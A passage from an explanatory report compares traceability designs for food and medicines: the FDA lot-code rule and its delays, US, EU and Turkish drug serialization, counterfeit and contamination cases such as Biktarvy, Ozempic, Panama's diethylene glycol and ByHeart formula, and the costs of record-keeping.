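Shortening the traceback by 86% shortens the whole investigation by only about a quarter. In a real outbreak the stages overlap, and investigators may start tracing several foods before the interviews end, so the saving could be smaller or larger than 12 days.

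How much those days matter depends on the food. After 34 days, the lettuce that made the first patients ill has been eaten or thrown away, so recalling that lot would not help. Finding the packer could still prevent illness if a dirty conveyor is contaminating new lettuce every day. People keep peanut butter for months, so much of the original lot may still be in kitchens, and a faster recall could reach it.

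Investigators can't simply look up a lot code if they don't know which food to trace, and sometimes they never find out. The Congressional Research Service found that the FDA has investigated more than 50 outbreaks since 2024 and has not identified the food in at least 10 of them. Those 10 account for at least 300 illnesses.

Lot codes might still help in some of these cases. The red onion investigation showed that groups of patients who ate at the same restaurants can point to an ingredient nobody remembered. Investigators could ask several such restaurants for the lot codes of every listed food they had received and look for a shared lot. This would not work for patients who bought food at different shops and ate it at home, or for a contaminated food that isn't on the list.

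### Warehouses that don't know the code

Distribution centres have the most trouble with the lot-code duty. A pallet may arrive with boxes from several lots, and workers may mix them further in a pick slot, the place they take boxes from to fill orders. Some centres have told the FDA that they would have to scan every case to know which lots they shipped. The FDA is not allowed to require tracking to the case level, so if those centres are right, the rule can require them to know which lots they shipped but can't require the most obvious way of finding out.

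In *Identifying Additional Flexibilities for Satisfying the Food Traceability Rule's Lot-Level Tracking Requirement*, a paper it put out for discussion in 2026, the FDA describes two possible alternatives to tracking exact lot codes in shipments to shops and restaurants. A distribution centre could report a range of codes that might be in the shipment, or it could infer the codes from when the boxes arrived and the order in which workers usually pick them. In the paper's example, the centre reports ten boxes each of lots 5, 6 and 7, and adds that lots 4 and 8 might also be included.

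At a public meeting in June, supporters said these methods reflect how food really moves and would cost much less, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Others warned that records based on assumptions could weaken the rule's public-health benefits.

How much a range weakens a traceback depends largely on its width. Return to the three restaurants, and suppose that 20 lots of romaine are on the market. Each restaurant's list contains the contaminated lot and some others, picked at random from the remaining 19. If a list has m codes in all, the expected number of innocent lots that appear on all three lists is

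19 × ((m − 1) / 19)³

With three codes on each list, this is about 0.02, so the contaminated lot is almost always the only one to investigate. With seven codes it is 0.6. With ten it is 2, so the FDA would typically have three lots to investigate instead of one. Real lists would overlap more than random ones, because lots packed in the same week tend to travel together. Still, when investigators have several restaurants to compare, a range of two or three codes looks fairly harmless, unlike a range of ten.

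The source of the lots in a range also matters. If they all came from packer P, the FDA can find the right packing house on the first attempt even when the range is wide, although the recall may cover more lettuce than necessary. In its paper, the FDA asks the industry whether ranges could be limited to lots from a single source.

A wrong guess about which lots were shipped does more damage than a wide range of possible lots. If lot 8 is contaminated and a warehouse that shipped it to a restaurant infers that it sent lots 5, 6 and 7 instead, lot 8 will be missing from that restaurant's list, and comparing the lists may rule it out. This is a good reason to require warehouses to state the other possible lots, as in the FDA's example, instead of sending only their best guess.

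### Waiting for 2028

Firms originally had to comply by 20 January 2026. The FDA proposed a 30-month delay, and in November 2025 Congress barred it from spending that year's funds to enforce the rule before 20 July 2028. In June 2026 the FDA's regulation setting the new date was still under review at the White House budget office, according to FDA's *Challenges and Solutions in Lot Level Food Traceability* (2026).

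The Cyclospora outbreak renewed the argument, and in August the Safe Food Coalition asked Congress to end the delay (Beach, 2026, *Coalition wants Congress to rescind delay of food traceability rule*). The rule already exempts restaurants and shops that sell no more than $250,000 of food a year, and the FDA plans to add certain restaurants and other small businesses with revenue of up to $1 million (Beach, 2026, *FDA meeting seeks to gather input on exemptions from Food Traceability Rule*). Each exempt restaurant reduces the number of places where a traceback can start from a code.

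Section 780, the provision that bars enforcement, also directs the FDA to look for "additional flexibilities" in lot-level tracking. As of early December 2026, the current stopgap funding law is due to expire on 11 December, and Congress could keep or drop the provision in the next one. Marler worries more about the flexibilities than the delay, and argues that the lot code is the only part of the rule that shortens a traceback. That slightly overstates the code's role, since uniform records from farms and restaurants would also save investigators time. But without the code and its source, investigators would again have to question every distributor.

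The FDA isn't ready either. The 2011 law required it to set up a system for receiving and analysing tracing data. It began developing one in 2022 and expected to finish by January 2026, but the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that month that the system was not in place. The FDA now expects it by July 2028. Until then, even if firms send their spreadsheets within 24 hours, tracing could be delayed while FDA staff combine them.

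Senate appropriators told the FDA not to delay enforcement beyond July 2028, while House appropriators asked for four pilot projects to find out whether investigators can trace food when restaurants, shops and warehouses record no lot codes. Those pilots could supply the comparison missing from the evidence on speed, especially if investigators traced the same shipments twice, once with the codes and once without. The FDA's June 2026 announcement about the rule gives results from the mock records requests but none from the pilots.

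## What do serial numbers on medicine packs let anyone see?

In 2011 Congress barred the FDA from requiring a pedigree (a history of previous owners) for food or making firms track individual cases. The Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013 required first pedigrees and then item-by-item tracking for prescription medicines. Sellers had to pass on each medicine's pedigree until November 2023, when electronic records of individually numbered packs were due to replace it.

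The European Union and Turkey number their packs too. All three systems use much the same code, so what people can see depends mostly on who records the sales and who may read the records.

Suppose a manufacturer sells one pack of blood-pressure tablets, number 7731 from lot B42, to wholesaler A. Wholesaler A sells it to wholesaler B, which sells it to a pharmacy, and the pharmacy dispenses it to a patient.

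### What a US buyer receives

The U.S. Code's *Pharmaceutical Distribution Supply Chain* (2014) requires the code on the pack to contain the drug's national code number, a serial number of up to 20 characters, the lot number and the expiry date. A "package" is the smallest unit the manufacturer intends to sell to a pharmacy. A bottle of 100 tablets therefore has one serial number, which stays on that bottle when a pharmacist counts 30 tablets into a patient's own bottle.

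At each sale, the seller gives the buyer two documents. The transaction information lists the drug, lot, date, seller and buyer, and since November 2023 the law has also required it to include every pack's identifier. In the transaction statement, the seller attests, among other things, that it is authorized to trade, did not knowingly ship a suspect product, and received the same two documents from the previous owner.

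This last declaration makes each statement depend on the one before it. B assures the pharmacy that it received A's statement, and A had assured B that it received the manufacturer's. If everyone is honest, the pharmacist has some assurance about the whole chain while knowing only B's name, but B's paperwork would not reveal whether A had lied.

The US records follow ownership, so they can miss some of the pack's physical journey. A haulier or storage company that never owns the medicine doesn't appear in the transaction information, whereas food firms have to record who carried the goods. A move between two warehouses of the same company doesn't count as a transaction. Dispensing doesn't either, so the record stops when the pharmacy buys the pack.

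### The pedigree that expired

From 2015 sellers also had to hand over a third document, the transaction history. This pedigree listed the details of every earlier sale back to the manufacturer. The U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* ends the duty to provide and receive it on 27 November 2023, the day electronic tracing of individual packs takes legal effect. The FDA confirmed in an October 2024 letter on exemptions that the duty ended on that date.

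The United States moved from a pedigree to linked records, with the pack's serial number as the shared identifier. But the pedigree contained less than its definition suggests. A wholesaler that bought directly from the manufacturer could leave out the lot number and the date of the first sale. If it sold to a second wholesaler, the history the second wholesaler passed on began with the first wholesaler and included a note that someone had vouched for the direct purchase. The history also did not have to identify pack 7731.

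Under the old rules, the pharmacist would have learned the names of both wholesalers, but now the pharmacist learns only B's. In the terms Golan and colleagues use for food, the records gained precision, but the pharmacist's own record lost depth.

Congress didn't explain in the statute why it dropped the history. Secrecy may have been one reason, because a history lets every customer see where its supplier buys, and the law requires traces to protect confidential commercial information. A history is also less useful once a pharmacist can ask the manufacturer directly about a serial number.

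### Tracing pack 7731

No US database holds the pack's whole path. FDA's *Enhanced Drug Distribution Security at the Package Level* (2024) recommends that each firm run its own system and share data securely with others. The manufacturer knows it sold pack 7731 to A, and B knows it bought the pack from A and sold it to the pharmacy. No one, including the FDA, routinely sees more of the path than that.

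If the pharmacist notices that the printing on the pack looks wrong, the law requires them to set the suspect stock aside and investigate. That includes checking the identifiers of at least three packs or 10% of the stock, whichever is more. The manufacturer has 24 hours to tell the pharmacist whether a number matches one it issued. This check bypasses both wholesalers, much as the lot code in the food rule lets an investigator skip distributors. It can show that the manufacturer issued number 7731, but not where the pack has been.

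A full trace happens only in a recall or an investigation of a suspect drug. Federal or state officials can start a trace, as can a firm in the chain that is investigating a suspect drug. Firms must then help gather the details of each sale back to the manufacturer. Michael Rowe, a consultant quoted in Pharmaceutical Commerce's *Trade & Channel Strategies 2025* (2025), says this almost requires "a rabbit hop of breadcrumb chasing".

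When officials ask for records, manufacturers and wholesalers normally have 24 hours to answer and pharmacies have two business days. If a pack passed through two wholesalers and the FDA asks each firm in turn, starting with the pharmacy, it may wait four days for the first wholesaler to name the manufacturer.

It can do better by working from both ends, because a medicine pack already names its supposed manufacturer, whereas investigators tracing lettuce have to discover the source. On the first day, the manufacturer says it sold pack 7731 to A. By the end of the second day, A says it sold the pack to B, and the pharmacy says it bought the pack from B. If everyone meets the legal limit and has the right records, the path is complete in two days. If the two trails don't meet, the number may be a copy, or one of the records is wrong.

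### Europe checks the ends

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/161* (2016) sets out the system that most EU countries have used since February 2019 under the Falsified Medicines Directive. The company that holds the marketing authorisation, here also the manufacturer, uploads the serial number of pack 7731 to a system of linked databases before releasing the pack. When the pharmacist dispenses the pack, a scan checks that the number is active and then cancels it. Anyone who later scans another pack with the same number gets an alert.

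Wholesalers scan much less. Wholesaler A doesn't have to check the pack because it bought it from the manufacturer. Wholesaler B does, because it bought the pack from another wholesaler, unless A distributes the product under contract for the company that holds the authorisation. B's scan shows that 7731 is active at that moment, but doesn't report that B bought the pack from A. This is why the EU system counts as an end-point check, even though wholesalers sometimes scan packs partway along the chain.

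The databases keep an audit trail of every operation on a serial number and who performed it. For pack 7731, the trail contains the upload, B's check and the pharmacy's cancellation. A firm may see only its own entries, the product's details and the number's status. The manufacturer can see that somebody cancelled 7731, but not which pharmacy did. Even the organisation that runs the database needs the firms' written agreement to read the trail, unless it is investigating a possible falsification.

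National regulators can obtain the trail immediately. They would find B and the pharmacy in it but not A, so they would have to fill the gap from the firms' own trading records.

### Turkey reports every sale

Turkey tried the European design first. In 2010, only manufacturers and pharmacists had to report to the new system. Wholesalers joined in 2012, and since then the country has had a central ledger, which the health ministry manages. Parmaksiz, Pisani and Kok (2020) reconstruct this history from documents and 16 interviews in *What Makes a National Pharmaceutical Track and Trace System Succeed?*

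The manufacturer reports making pack 7731 and then reports selling it to A. A confirms that the pack has arrived, and the database compares the two reports. The same happens when A sells the pack to B and when B sells it to the pharmacy. The pharmacy then reports the sale to the patient. According to a 2019 legal survey by the US Library of Congress, the database checks each transaction in real time and rejects any that doesn't fit the pack's recorded history. If another wholesaler tried to sell 7731 while the database showed it in B's warehouse, the database should reject the sale.

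The main motive for the system was to stop fraud against the state health insurer. Pharmacies used to cut the barcode from each box they sold and send it in for payment, and some sent in forged barcodes for medicines they had never sold. The insurer now pays only if the pharmacist has scanned the pack. The insurer covers about 95% of the market, so hardly any firm can afford to stay out.

That leverage may be hard to reproduce. Parmaksiz and colleagues expect firms and insurers in a more divided market to resist putting competitive data in one place, and suggest that a distributed database might be more feasible there. They also describe a weakness of the central design, which is that pharmacists couldn't sell medicines when the Turkish system was inaccessible. Under the EU regulation, a pharmacist who can't reach the database can write down the code and check it later.

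Interviewees credited the ledger with faster, better-targeted recalls and closer monitoring of stocks. The researchers tried but failed to check such accounts against official figures, so the evidence for these benefits is mostly testimony from people who built, ran or used the system.

### Who sees pack 7731

The table assumes that all the firms comply fully. For the EU, it shows only what the databases reveal, although firms there also have their ordinary invoices.

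| | United States | European Union | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Its own sale to A | Whether the number is active | Its own reports, and whether the ledger accepts them |
| Wholesaler B | A and the pharmacy | Whether the number is active | Its purchase and its sale, and whether the ledger accepts them |
| Pharmacist | B, and on request whether the number matches the manufacturer's | Whether the number is active | Its purchase from B, and whether the ledger accepts the sale |
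| Regulator | Nothing until it asks, then each sale from the firms involved | The upload, B's check and the cancellation | Every sale, including the one to the patient |

No wholesaler or pharmacist in these systems needs to see the whole chain. The systems differ far more in what regulators can see. The Turkish ministry has a pack's path before anyone suspects a problem, the FDA has to assemble it afterwards, and a European regulator sees a few points along it.

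Repackaging breaks the link between a pack's old and new serial numbers unless somebody records both. A US repackager puts a new identifier on each pack and must keep records connecting it to the original for at least six years. In the EU, a trader who relabels imported packs cancels the old numbers and uploads new ones, but the central hub links the two sets only by batch. A regulator using the hub's records could therefore trace a relabelled pack to a group of old packs, but not to the specific original.

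### When the file and the boxes disagree

In the United States, medicines travel by truck and their data are sent separately, usually as an electronic file. A wholesaler or pharmacy is not allowed to accept ownership until the seller has provided the data, so a missing file can delay a delivery even when nothing is wrong with the medicine.

Packaging World reported in 2021 that an industry working group had identified about 19 kinds of mismatch. A major one is "product without data", where the file doesn't mention some of the packs that arrive. In *Manufacturers largely met May DSCSA deadline without major issues, experts say* (Eglovitch, 2025), the head of an industry body describes more mundane faults, including badly printed barcodes, wrong codes and scanners that wholesalers had set up incorrectly. Firms also have no central directory for looking up each other's product and location numbers.

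Sealed cases cause a subtler problem because buyers infer which packs are inside without scanning them. A wholesaler that receives thousands of packs would rather not open every case, so the seller sends a file listing the serial numbers inside, and the wholesaler scans only the code on the case. The FDA accepts this as long as the original seal is intact. Turkish manufacturers similarly made wholesalers order in fixed quantities, which let the manufacturers scan shipping cases instead of each box.

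Suppose a factory worker finds a damaged pack, number 7730, and replaces it with 7731 after the computer has listed the contents of the case. The case passes sealed from the manufacturer to A and from A to B, and all three firms record a sale of 7730. Nobody notices the mistake until B opens the case to fill the pharmacy's order and finds 7731, for which it has no data. B has to treat the pack as a possible problem until it sorts this out, although nothing is wrong with the medicine. Food warehouses that infer lot codes from their picking order run the same risk.

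Before the November 2023 deadline, the head of the software company LSPedia said that 10% of the data it received from customers contained errors, according to RAPS, the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society. By June 2025, the median level of accurate data exchange was 98.5% at the item level, according to a survey by the Healthcare Distribution Alliance, the wholesalers' trade body (RAPS, 2025). The two figures may not measure the same thing, so they don't give a reliable rate of improvement.

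At 98.5% accuracy, a wholesaler that receives 100,000 packs a day would have faulty data for 1,500 of them. If errors occur independently, about 96% of packs sold three times would have accurate data at every sale (0.985³). That is much better than the food firms did in the Inspector General's test, but each error can stop a delivery of medicine, whereas a food firm with a missing lot number could keep trading.

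### Delays, and a gap in the records

The FDA repeatedly postponed enforcement for this reason. In August 2023 it announced a "stabilization period" that gave firms until 27 November 2024 to get their systems working. Shortly before that period ended, it said that firms still couldn't fix missing or wrong data without significantly delaying deliveries, including of medicines in short supply. It then exempted manufacturers, repackagers, wholesalers and larger pharmacies that had at least started to connect their systems. Small pharmacies had already received a separate exemption in June 2024, which did not depend on their having started. Each group got its own end date:

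| Who | Exempt until |
|---|---|
| Manufacturers and repackagers | 27 May 2025 |
| Wholesalers | 27 August 2025 |
| Larger pharmacies | 27 November 2025 |
| Small pharmacies | 27 November 2026, later extended to 27 November 2027 |

The data improved as the dates approached. In the Partnership for DSCSA Governance's *DSCSA Implementation Survey Results* (2025), the share of wholesalers that routinely received complete data from at least 80% of their suppliers rose from 4% in June 2024 to 93% in September 2025. Among pharmacies, it rose from 24% to 70%. The samples were small and changed from round to round. The last round included only 16 wholesalers, and only two pharmacies answered all four surveys. The exact percentages are therefore unreliable, but the upward trend is clear enough.

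About four in ten pharmacies said they were not actively checking the data they received. If a pharmacy never compares the file with its delivery, an error in the file can remain until an investigator needs the record.

The United States dropped its pedigree requirement on schedule in November 2023, so sellers no longer had to pass on a medicine's history. But the FDA did not yet enforce the linked records meant to replace it, or insist on serial numbers in the sales data. These exemptions lasted between 18 months and two years, depending on the type of firm. During that time, a firm that received a trace request had to supply details only of sales it had taken part in, much as in the one-step system for food.

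Small pharmacies, here meaning those owned by a company with 25 or fewer full-time pharmacists and pharmacy technicians, are still in that position. FDA's *Drug Supply Chain Security Act Exemptions from Certain Requirements Under Section 582* (2024) explains that their suppliers may leave the pack identifiers out of the sales data. The older rules also let a wholesaler that bought directly from the manufacturer leave out the lot number. A small pharmacy's purchase records could therefore lack both numbers, even though they are on the boxes on its shelves.

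The 2013 law set a May 2022 deadline for a study of whether such pharmacies could manage electronic tracing. Pharmaceutical Commerce's *FDA Launches Small Dispenser Assessment, Grants DSCSA Exemptions* (2026) reported that the FDA launched its survey for that study only in August 2026. The FDA's *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act* says the extension to November 2027 allows time to finish the study, publish it for comment and hold a public meeting.

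Larger firms also face a change to the drug codes that form part of every pack identifier. The FDA is running out of ten-digit codes and plans to move to twelve digits. Manufacturers will have to change their barcodes, and everyone's databases will have to handle both old and new codes.

### Recalls still go by lot

The FDA tells patients to compare the lot number on their medicine's label with the one in the recall notice. A manufacturing fault is likely to affect the whole lot, so the manufacturer of the blood-pressure tablets would gain little by listing thousands of serial numbers when "lot B42" covers them all. A single pack's serial number is more useful when the problem is theft or a suspected fake.

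Serial-number data could still help firms find the lot, because the identifier that now accompanies each sale includes the lot number. B should be able to search for B42 and contact only the pharmacies that bought it. But TraceLink, which sells tracing software, says that recall notices are not connected to this data and that wholesalers sometimes can't tell who bought an affected lot. Its account is undated and may describe the period before most wholesalers had complete records.

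The European and Turkish systems can also block a recalled pack at the counter. In the EU, the company responsible for the medicine cancels the recalled packs' numbers in the database, so the pharmacist's scan fails. Turkish officials can block sales in the ledger. The United States has no shared database for this, so pharmacies rely on notices, and a pharmacy that overlooks one may keep dispensing lot B42.

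The EU can therefore stop a pack without knowing where it is. But somebody still has to find and remove the packs, and Parmaksiz and colleagues point out that a system that doesn't follow medicines through the whole supply chain limits the ability to recall them. With the Turkish ledger, a pack can be both stopped and located until the pharmacist hands it over. After that, patients can scan the box with a phone app to check whether the manufacturer has recalled it.

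## Which failures does neither design catch?

A pharmacist who scans a pack or reads its history learns what other people have recorded about it. Those records may be false or belong to a different pack. Even accurate records may protect nobody, because the contamination happened before the first entry or because shops ignore a warning. Seeing every hop helps with some of these failures, but not most.

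### Forged papers for HIV medicines

In August 2020, a customer told White Cross Pharmacy in Brawley, California, that a bottle of the HIV medicine Biktarvy contained the painkiller Tylenol. The pharmacy had bought the bottle from Safe Chain Solutions, a wholesaler in Maryland, according to BioSpace's *Gilead Alleges $250 Million of Counterfeit HIV Drugs Were Sold*. The pharmacy informed Gilead Sciences, which makes Biktarvy. In a lawsuit unsealed in January 2022, Gilead accused dozens of companies of selling pharmacies more than 85,000 counterfeit bottles over two years, according to Axios' *Gilead says ring of drug suppliers sold counterfeit HIV medication* (2022).

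Suppliers had bought many of the medicines from HIV patients who were homeless or addicted. Partnership for Safe Medicines' *Fake HIV medication has made its way to U.S. pharmacies—and patients* (2021) describes how the network removed identifying information from the bottles, refilled and resealed them, and sold them through distributors with forged pedigrees. Some bottles contained the wrong HIV drug or pebbles. One patient received an antipsychotic and could no longer walk or speak, according to the same group's *Fake HIV medication reached U.S. pharmacies—and patients*.

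US law at the time still required sellers to pass on a pedigree, so pharmacists received what looked like the medicine's history. In July 2021 Gilead investigated bottles that a pharmacy in Tyler, Texas, had bought from Scripts Wholesale. The pedigree papers traced the bottles to AmerisourceBergen, an authorised distributor, but Gilead said the papers were fake.

The pharmacist could check only the last line of that history, which recorded the pharmacy's own purchase. Checking earlier lines meant asking the firms listed, and a respected distributor's name makes that seem unnecessary. One-step records would have given the pharmacist less false comfort, because they contain only that last line. An investigator could have exposed the forgery with either design, by calling AmerisourceBergen about the full history or by following one-step records back to a seller that couldn't show where it had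 bought the bottles.

The US check on serial numbers wouldn't have helped much, because US tracing records don't cover dispensing. A refilled bottle with its original code could pass. In Europe, the first pharmacy would already have cancelled the number, so the second would have received an alert even if the pedigree looked convincing.

Much of this is still Gilead's account, and Safe Chain's lawyer denied the allegations. In July 2023 a federal judge refused to unfreeze assets belonging to Scripts Wholesale and ruled that Gilead was likely to win its case, according to Law360's *Gilead Sciences, Inc. et al v. Safe Chain Solutions, LLC et al*. Gilead and Safe Chain settled in February 2024 on terms that bar Safe Chain from buying certain Gilead products.

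In a complaint, Gilead (2026) alleges that licensed pharmacies have been selling counterfeits to other pharmacies through online marketplaces. These sites typically hide the seller's identity until the medicine arrives. If so, the buyer doesn't even know who its immediate supplier is when it orders.

### Ozempic pens with genuine numbers

Counterfeiters can also copy a number from a genuine pack. In October 2023, regulators announced that wholesalers in the EU and the UK had received pens falsely labelled as the diabetes medicine Ozempic. The pens had German labels and came from wholesalers in Austria and Germany. According to the European Medicines Agency, their batch and serial numbers belonged to genuine packs.

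The numbers were already inactive or decommissioned, so scanning them set off an alert, according to the French regulator's notice, ANSM's *L'EMA alerte sur la circulation de stylos Ozempic falsifiés* (2023). Pharmacies had probably dispensed the genuine packs, though a number can become inactive for other reasons. Checks of the packs' safety features uncovered the fakes, according to the Finnish regulator's notice, Fimea's *European Medicines Agency warns about falsified Ozempic products*. Two wholesalers in the UK had bought the pens from legitimate suppliers, but the British regulator said that none had reached patients there (MHRA, 2023).

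The alert couldn't show what was in the pens. An official laboratory tested them and found insulin glulisine, a fast-acting insulin, instead of semaglutide, Ozempic's active substance, according to EDQM's *OMCL confirms falsification of Ozempic® batches*. Injecting it could have caused dangerously low blood sugar.

The counterfeiters would have done better to copy numbers from packs that pharmacies had not yet sold. Suppose they put one such number on 50 fake packs. All 50 could pass a wholesaler's check. The first pack a pharmacy dispensed with that number, whether fake or genuine, would pass and cancel the number, and the other 50 would then set off alerts. One copied number can therefore get at most one fake past the pharmacists' scans, but if a fake does get through, the genuine pack will be stopped when it is scanned.

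The table shows what a pharmacist would learn about a fake that carries a genuine number.

| Design | Number from a pack already dispensed | Number from a pack still on sale |
|---|---|---|
| Adjacent-hop records | The seller's name | The seller's name |
| Pedigree | A history that the forger may have written | A history that the forger may have written |
| Linked records, as in the US | The manufacturer issued the number; a full trace might find conflicting paths | The manufacturer issued the number; a full trace might find conflicting paths |
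| Central ledger, as in Turkey | A patient already has this pack | The seller doesn't own this pack, unless it really does hold the genuine one |
| End-point check, as in the EU | The number is inactive | Nothing wrong, if this is the first copy dispensed |

The central ledger does best here because it records each number's current owner as well as its status. But a criminal who buys a genuine, unsold pack and replaces the pens inside would defeat all five designs. European packs have a seal that shows whether someone has opened them, which can reveal this swap.

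### The glycerin that reached Panama

In 2006 people in Panama began to die after taking cough syrup and other medicines from a government laboratory. The laboratory thought it had used glycerin, a harmless sweetener, but the barrels contained diethylene glycol, an industrial solvent. A prosecutor later said tests had confirmed at least 94 deaths and officials were investigating another 293 (CBS News, *Panama Links Deaths To Contaminated Meds*).

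*A Toxic Pipeline* (Bogdanich and Hooker, 2007), a New York Times series, traced 46 barrels of syrup to a factory in the Chinese town of Hengxiang. The syrup had gone to a Spanish company and then to Medicom, a Panamanian firm that sold it to the state. The Los Angeles Times article *Panama agency's prepared 'medicine' has deadly effects* reported that a Chinese investigation found the syrup was labeled "TD glycerin", which a buyer could easily mistake for ordinary glycerin. Medical Xpress (2009) reported that the Chinese sellers allegedly told the Spanish firm it was 99.5% pure glycerin.

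A certificate of analysis is supposed to show what a shipment contains and where it came from. According to *F.D.A. Tracked Poisoned Drugs, but Trail Went Cold in China* (2007), the syrup passed through five hands, and the factory's original certificate didn't travel with it. Traders reissued the certificate without the names of the manufacturer and the previous owner, so later buyers didn't know who had made the syrup. Bogdanich and Hooker point out that a trader who knew the factory's name might have discovered, as they did, that it wasn't certified to make pharmaceutical ingredients.

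Of these cases, Panama is the best argument for seeing beyond one's neighbour. With one-step records, the laboratory would have known about Medicom, and Medicom about the Spanish company. Both entries would have been true and would have worried no one. An intact pedigree would have given every buyer the factory's name. But the traders controlled the papers, and a trader has a commercial reason to hide its supplier from a customer who might otherwise buy direct.

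Linked records or a central ledger could have preserved the name only if they had started at the factory and covered firms in China, Spain and Panama. A Panamanian ledger that began at the border would have correctly recorded a delivery from a Spanish company to Medicom, but wrongly listed the product as glycerin.

An end-point check that tested the liquid would have prevented the deaths. The Los Angeles Times describes testing at the Panamanian laboratories as "poor to nonexistent". Tracing had already failed once, in the 1990s, when diethylene glycol reached Haiti through six parties, again without the factory's certificate, and the FDA lost the trail in China.

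### Accurate records of a contaminated drug

In July 2018 regulators in Europe and the United States announced recalls of valsartan, a blood-pressure medicine. The active ingredient, from the Chinese manufacturer Zhejiang Huahai, contained NDMA, which probably causes cancer in people. The company had changed its production process years earlier, and the new process created NDMA as a by-product. Routine tests missed it because they weren't designed to detect it.

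If pack 7731, the blood-pressure tablets from the earlier example, had contained this valsartan, every system would have shown a genuine pack from a legitimate manufacturer, without anyone forging a certificate or copying a code. Europe's scanning system was still seven months from starting, but it would not have caught the problem either.

Serialization begins when the manufacturer numbers the finished pack, after the ingredient has gone into the tablets. To link a pack to its ingredient, an investigator needs the manufacturer's own production records, which show which lots of ingredient went into which lots of tablets. Recording every hop from the manufacturer to the patient does not supply that information.

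### Recalled formula on the shelves

On 7 November 2025 the CDC alerted the FDA to 13 babies with botulism who had all consumed ByHeart powdered formula. ByHeart recalled two lots the next day and all its formula on 11 November. The evidence against the brand was already strong, as FDA's *Outbreak Investigation of Infant Botulism* (2025) describes. Of 84 infants treated for botulism since August, 36 had consumed powdered formula, and 15 of those had consumed ByHeart. The brand had about 1% of the US market, so we would expect fewer than one of the 36 to have consumed it by chance.

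The FDA began its traceback on 19 November, eight days after the full recall. It didn't need the traceback to decide what shops should remove, because the parents knew the brand and the recall covered every can. The FDA eventually counted 48 cases. All the babies went to hospital and none died.

Removing the formula was harder than identifying it. The FDA (2025) told the industry that inspectors made more than 4,000 checks and found recalled formula on sale at over 175 locations in 36 states. That is roughly one location for every 23 checks, although inspectors may have checked some shops more than once and may not have chosen shops at random.

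Walmart, a ByHeart customer, received written notices of the formula recall on 8 and 11 November. *Walmart, Inc* (2025), an FDA warning letter, reports that inspectors still found the formula in its stores in 21 states between 12 and 26 November. Some store staff hadn't heard about the recall or didn't know which lots it covered. Others had removed only some of the cans or had stocked deliveries that arrived after the notice. The recall had grown from two lots to the whole brand in three days, which may have added to the confusion.

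On 20 November, inspectors found single-serve packs of the recalled formula at a $2 discount at a Target store in Arkansas, according to Food Safety News' *FDA warns retailers who failed to pull recalled ByHeart formula* (2025). Several shops put customers' returned cans back on sale.

It is less clear how long this went on. In its letter to the industry, the FDA said that in one case the formula was still on sale more than three weeks after the recall began. But in a press release issued the same day, it said it had received no reports of formula on shelves since 26 November, 18 days after the recall began. In a January update, it said such reports were still coming in, though that sentence may have been left over from an earlier update. The Walmart letter supports a figure of at least 15 days after the full recall, and the three-week figure probably refers to a single shop.

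None of the five designs would have produced a more useful list of retailers, since Walmart already knew that it sold ByHeart. A block at the till could have helped, as it does in the Turkish and European medicine systems. The ordinary product barcode would have been enough for this recall, because every lot was affected. But one Target store sold recalled formula on 16 November despite an electronic block (Aleccia, 2025, *FDA accuses Walmart, Target, Kroger and Alberstons of botched botulism recalls*).

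### From the formula to the milk

The FDA's traceback went well. It traced five lots of formula that 12 of the babies had consumed back to 14 base mixes and eight lots of milk powder. It also traced eight lots of milk powder to 33 lots of liquid milk, according to the FDA's *Clostridium botulinum/Infant Formula/Nov 2025*. Genetic tests then matched bacteria from the milk powder to bacteria from the formula and a sick baby.

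FDA inspectors concluded that raw materials were "more likely the source of the outbreak" than the plant's equipment and storage (quoted in Marler, 2026, *FDA's ByHeart inspection report is finally public*). But the agency couldn't establish how the bacteria got in. It knew where to look from the records and tests, but would have to find the explanation at the farms, the dryer or the factory.

Tracing forward from the milk went worse. In 2025 the FDA asked the supplier, Organic West Milk, which other formula makers used its milk. The company left out the manufacturers of Nara Organics formula, according to the FDA's *Outbreak Investigation of Infant Botulism* (2026). In April and May 2026, four babies who had consumed Nara formula developed botulism. Organic West then told the FDA that its earlier list had been incomplete.

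In June the FDA said it didn't have enough evidence to call the milk the source of the new outbreak. By August the bacteria in Nara's formula had matched those in ByHeart's, and *Federal officials close investigation into outbreak of infant botulism traced to formula* (Beach, 2026) reported that the FDA had identified the milk as the source. If so, a complete list could have led the FDA to Nara months before those babies fell ill.

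Nara's suppliers may well have had their own records of the purchases missing from Organic West's list. The FDA had no reason to ask them, because it didn't know they were customers. A central ledger like Turkey's could have exposed the omission without anyone having to guess whom to ask, but only if it included the European factories that made Nara's formula.

### A true path and a safe product

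A record shows who claimed to hold an item, but someone has to inspect or test the item to find out what it was. A problem with one doesn't imply a problem with the other. A sealed bottle that a patient sold and a wholesaler resold with forged papers might contain good Biktarvy, whereas the contaminated valsartan could have had genuine papers all the way from the factory. Likewise, every hop of the travel booking can have an accurate record even though the ticket is for the wrong weekend.

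Tests also miss contamination. The FDA warns that a negative result doesn't rule out botulism bacteria in formula, and ByHeart found them in only six of 36 samples. If one sample in six from a contaminated batch tests positive, testing a single sample will miss the contamination 83% of the time. A 95% chance of at least one positive result requires 17 samples (1 − (5/6)¹⁷ ≈ 0.95), assuming the samples are independent.

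Records make a positive test result more useful. If a laboratory finds bacteria in one can of formula, the factory's lot records show which other cans contain the same milk powder.

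## What does each design cost, and who pays?

The FDA has estimated the paperwork for both of its food-tracing designs. Its *Establishment, Maintenance, and Availability of Records; Additional Traceability Records for Certain Foods*, a 2026 filing with the White House budget office, puts one-step records at 2.7 million hours of work a year. The lot-code rule adds 20.4 million hours, even though it covers only the foods on the FDA's list. At the FDA's labour rate of $44.66 an hour, one-step records cost about $119 million a year and the lot-code records another $912 million.

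Most of the extra time goes on shipping and receiving records. The FDA expects firms to make almost three billion of these a year and to spend about 20 seconds on each, or 27 cents' worth of labour. Each second added or removed changes the annual total by about $37 million. Some industry commenters put the cost at $1 or more a case, and one record can cover many cases. An AI agent can write a log entry without using anyone's time, so the largest item in the food estimate would almost disappear in an agent chain.

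### The bill for the lot code

In its main 2022 analysis, the FDA estimated that the rule would cost US firms $570 million a year in 2020 dollars. Its economists added up 20 years of costs, discounting later costs by 7% a year, and spread the total evenly over the period. The estimate is lower than the 2026 figure, probably in part because the economists allowed for firms that already keep similar records.

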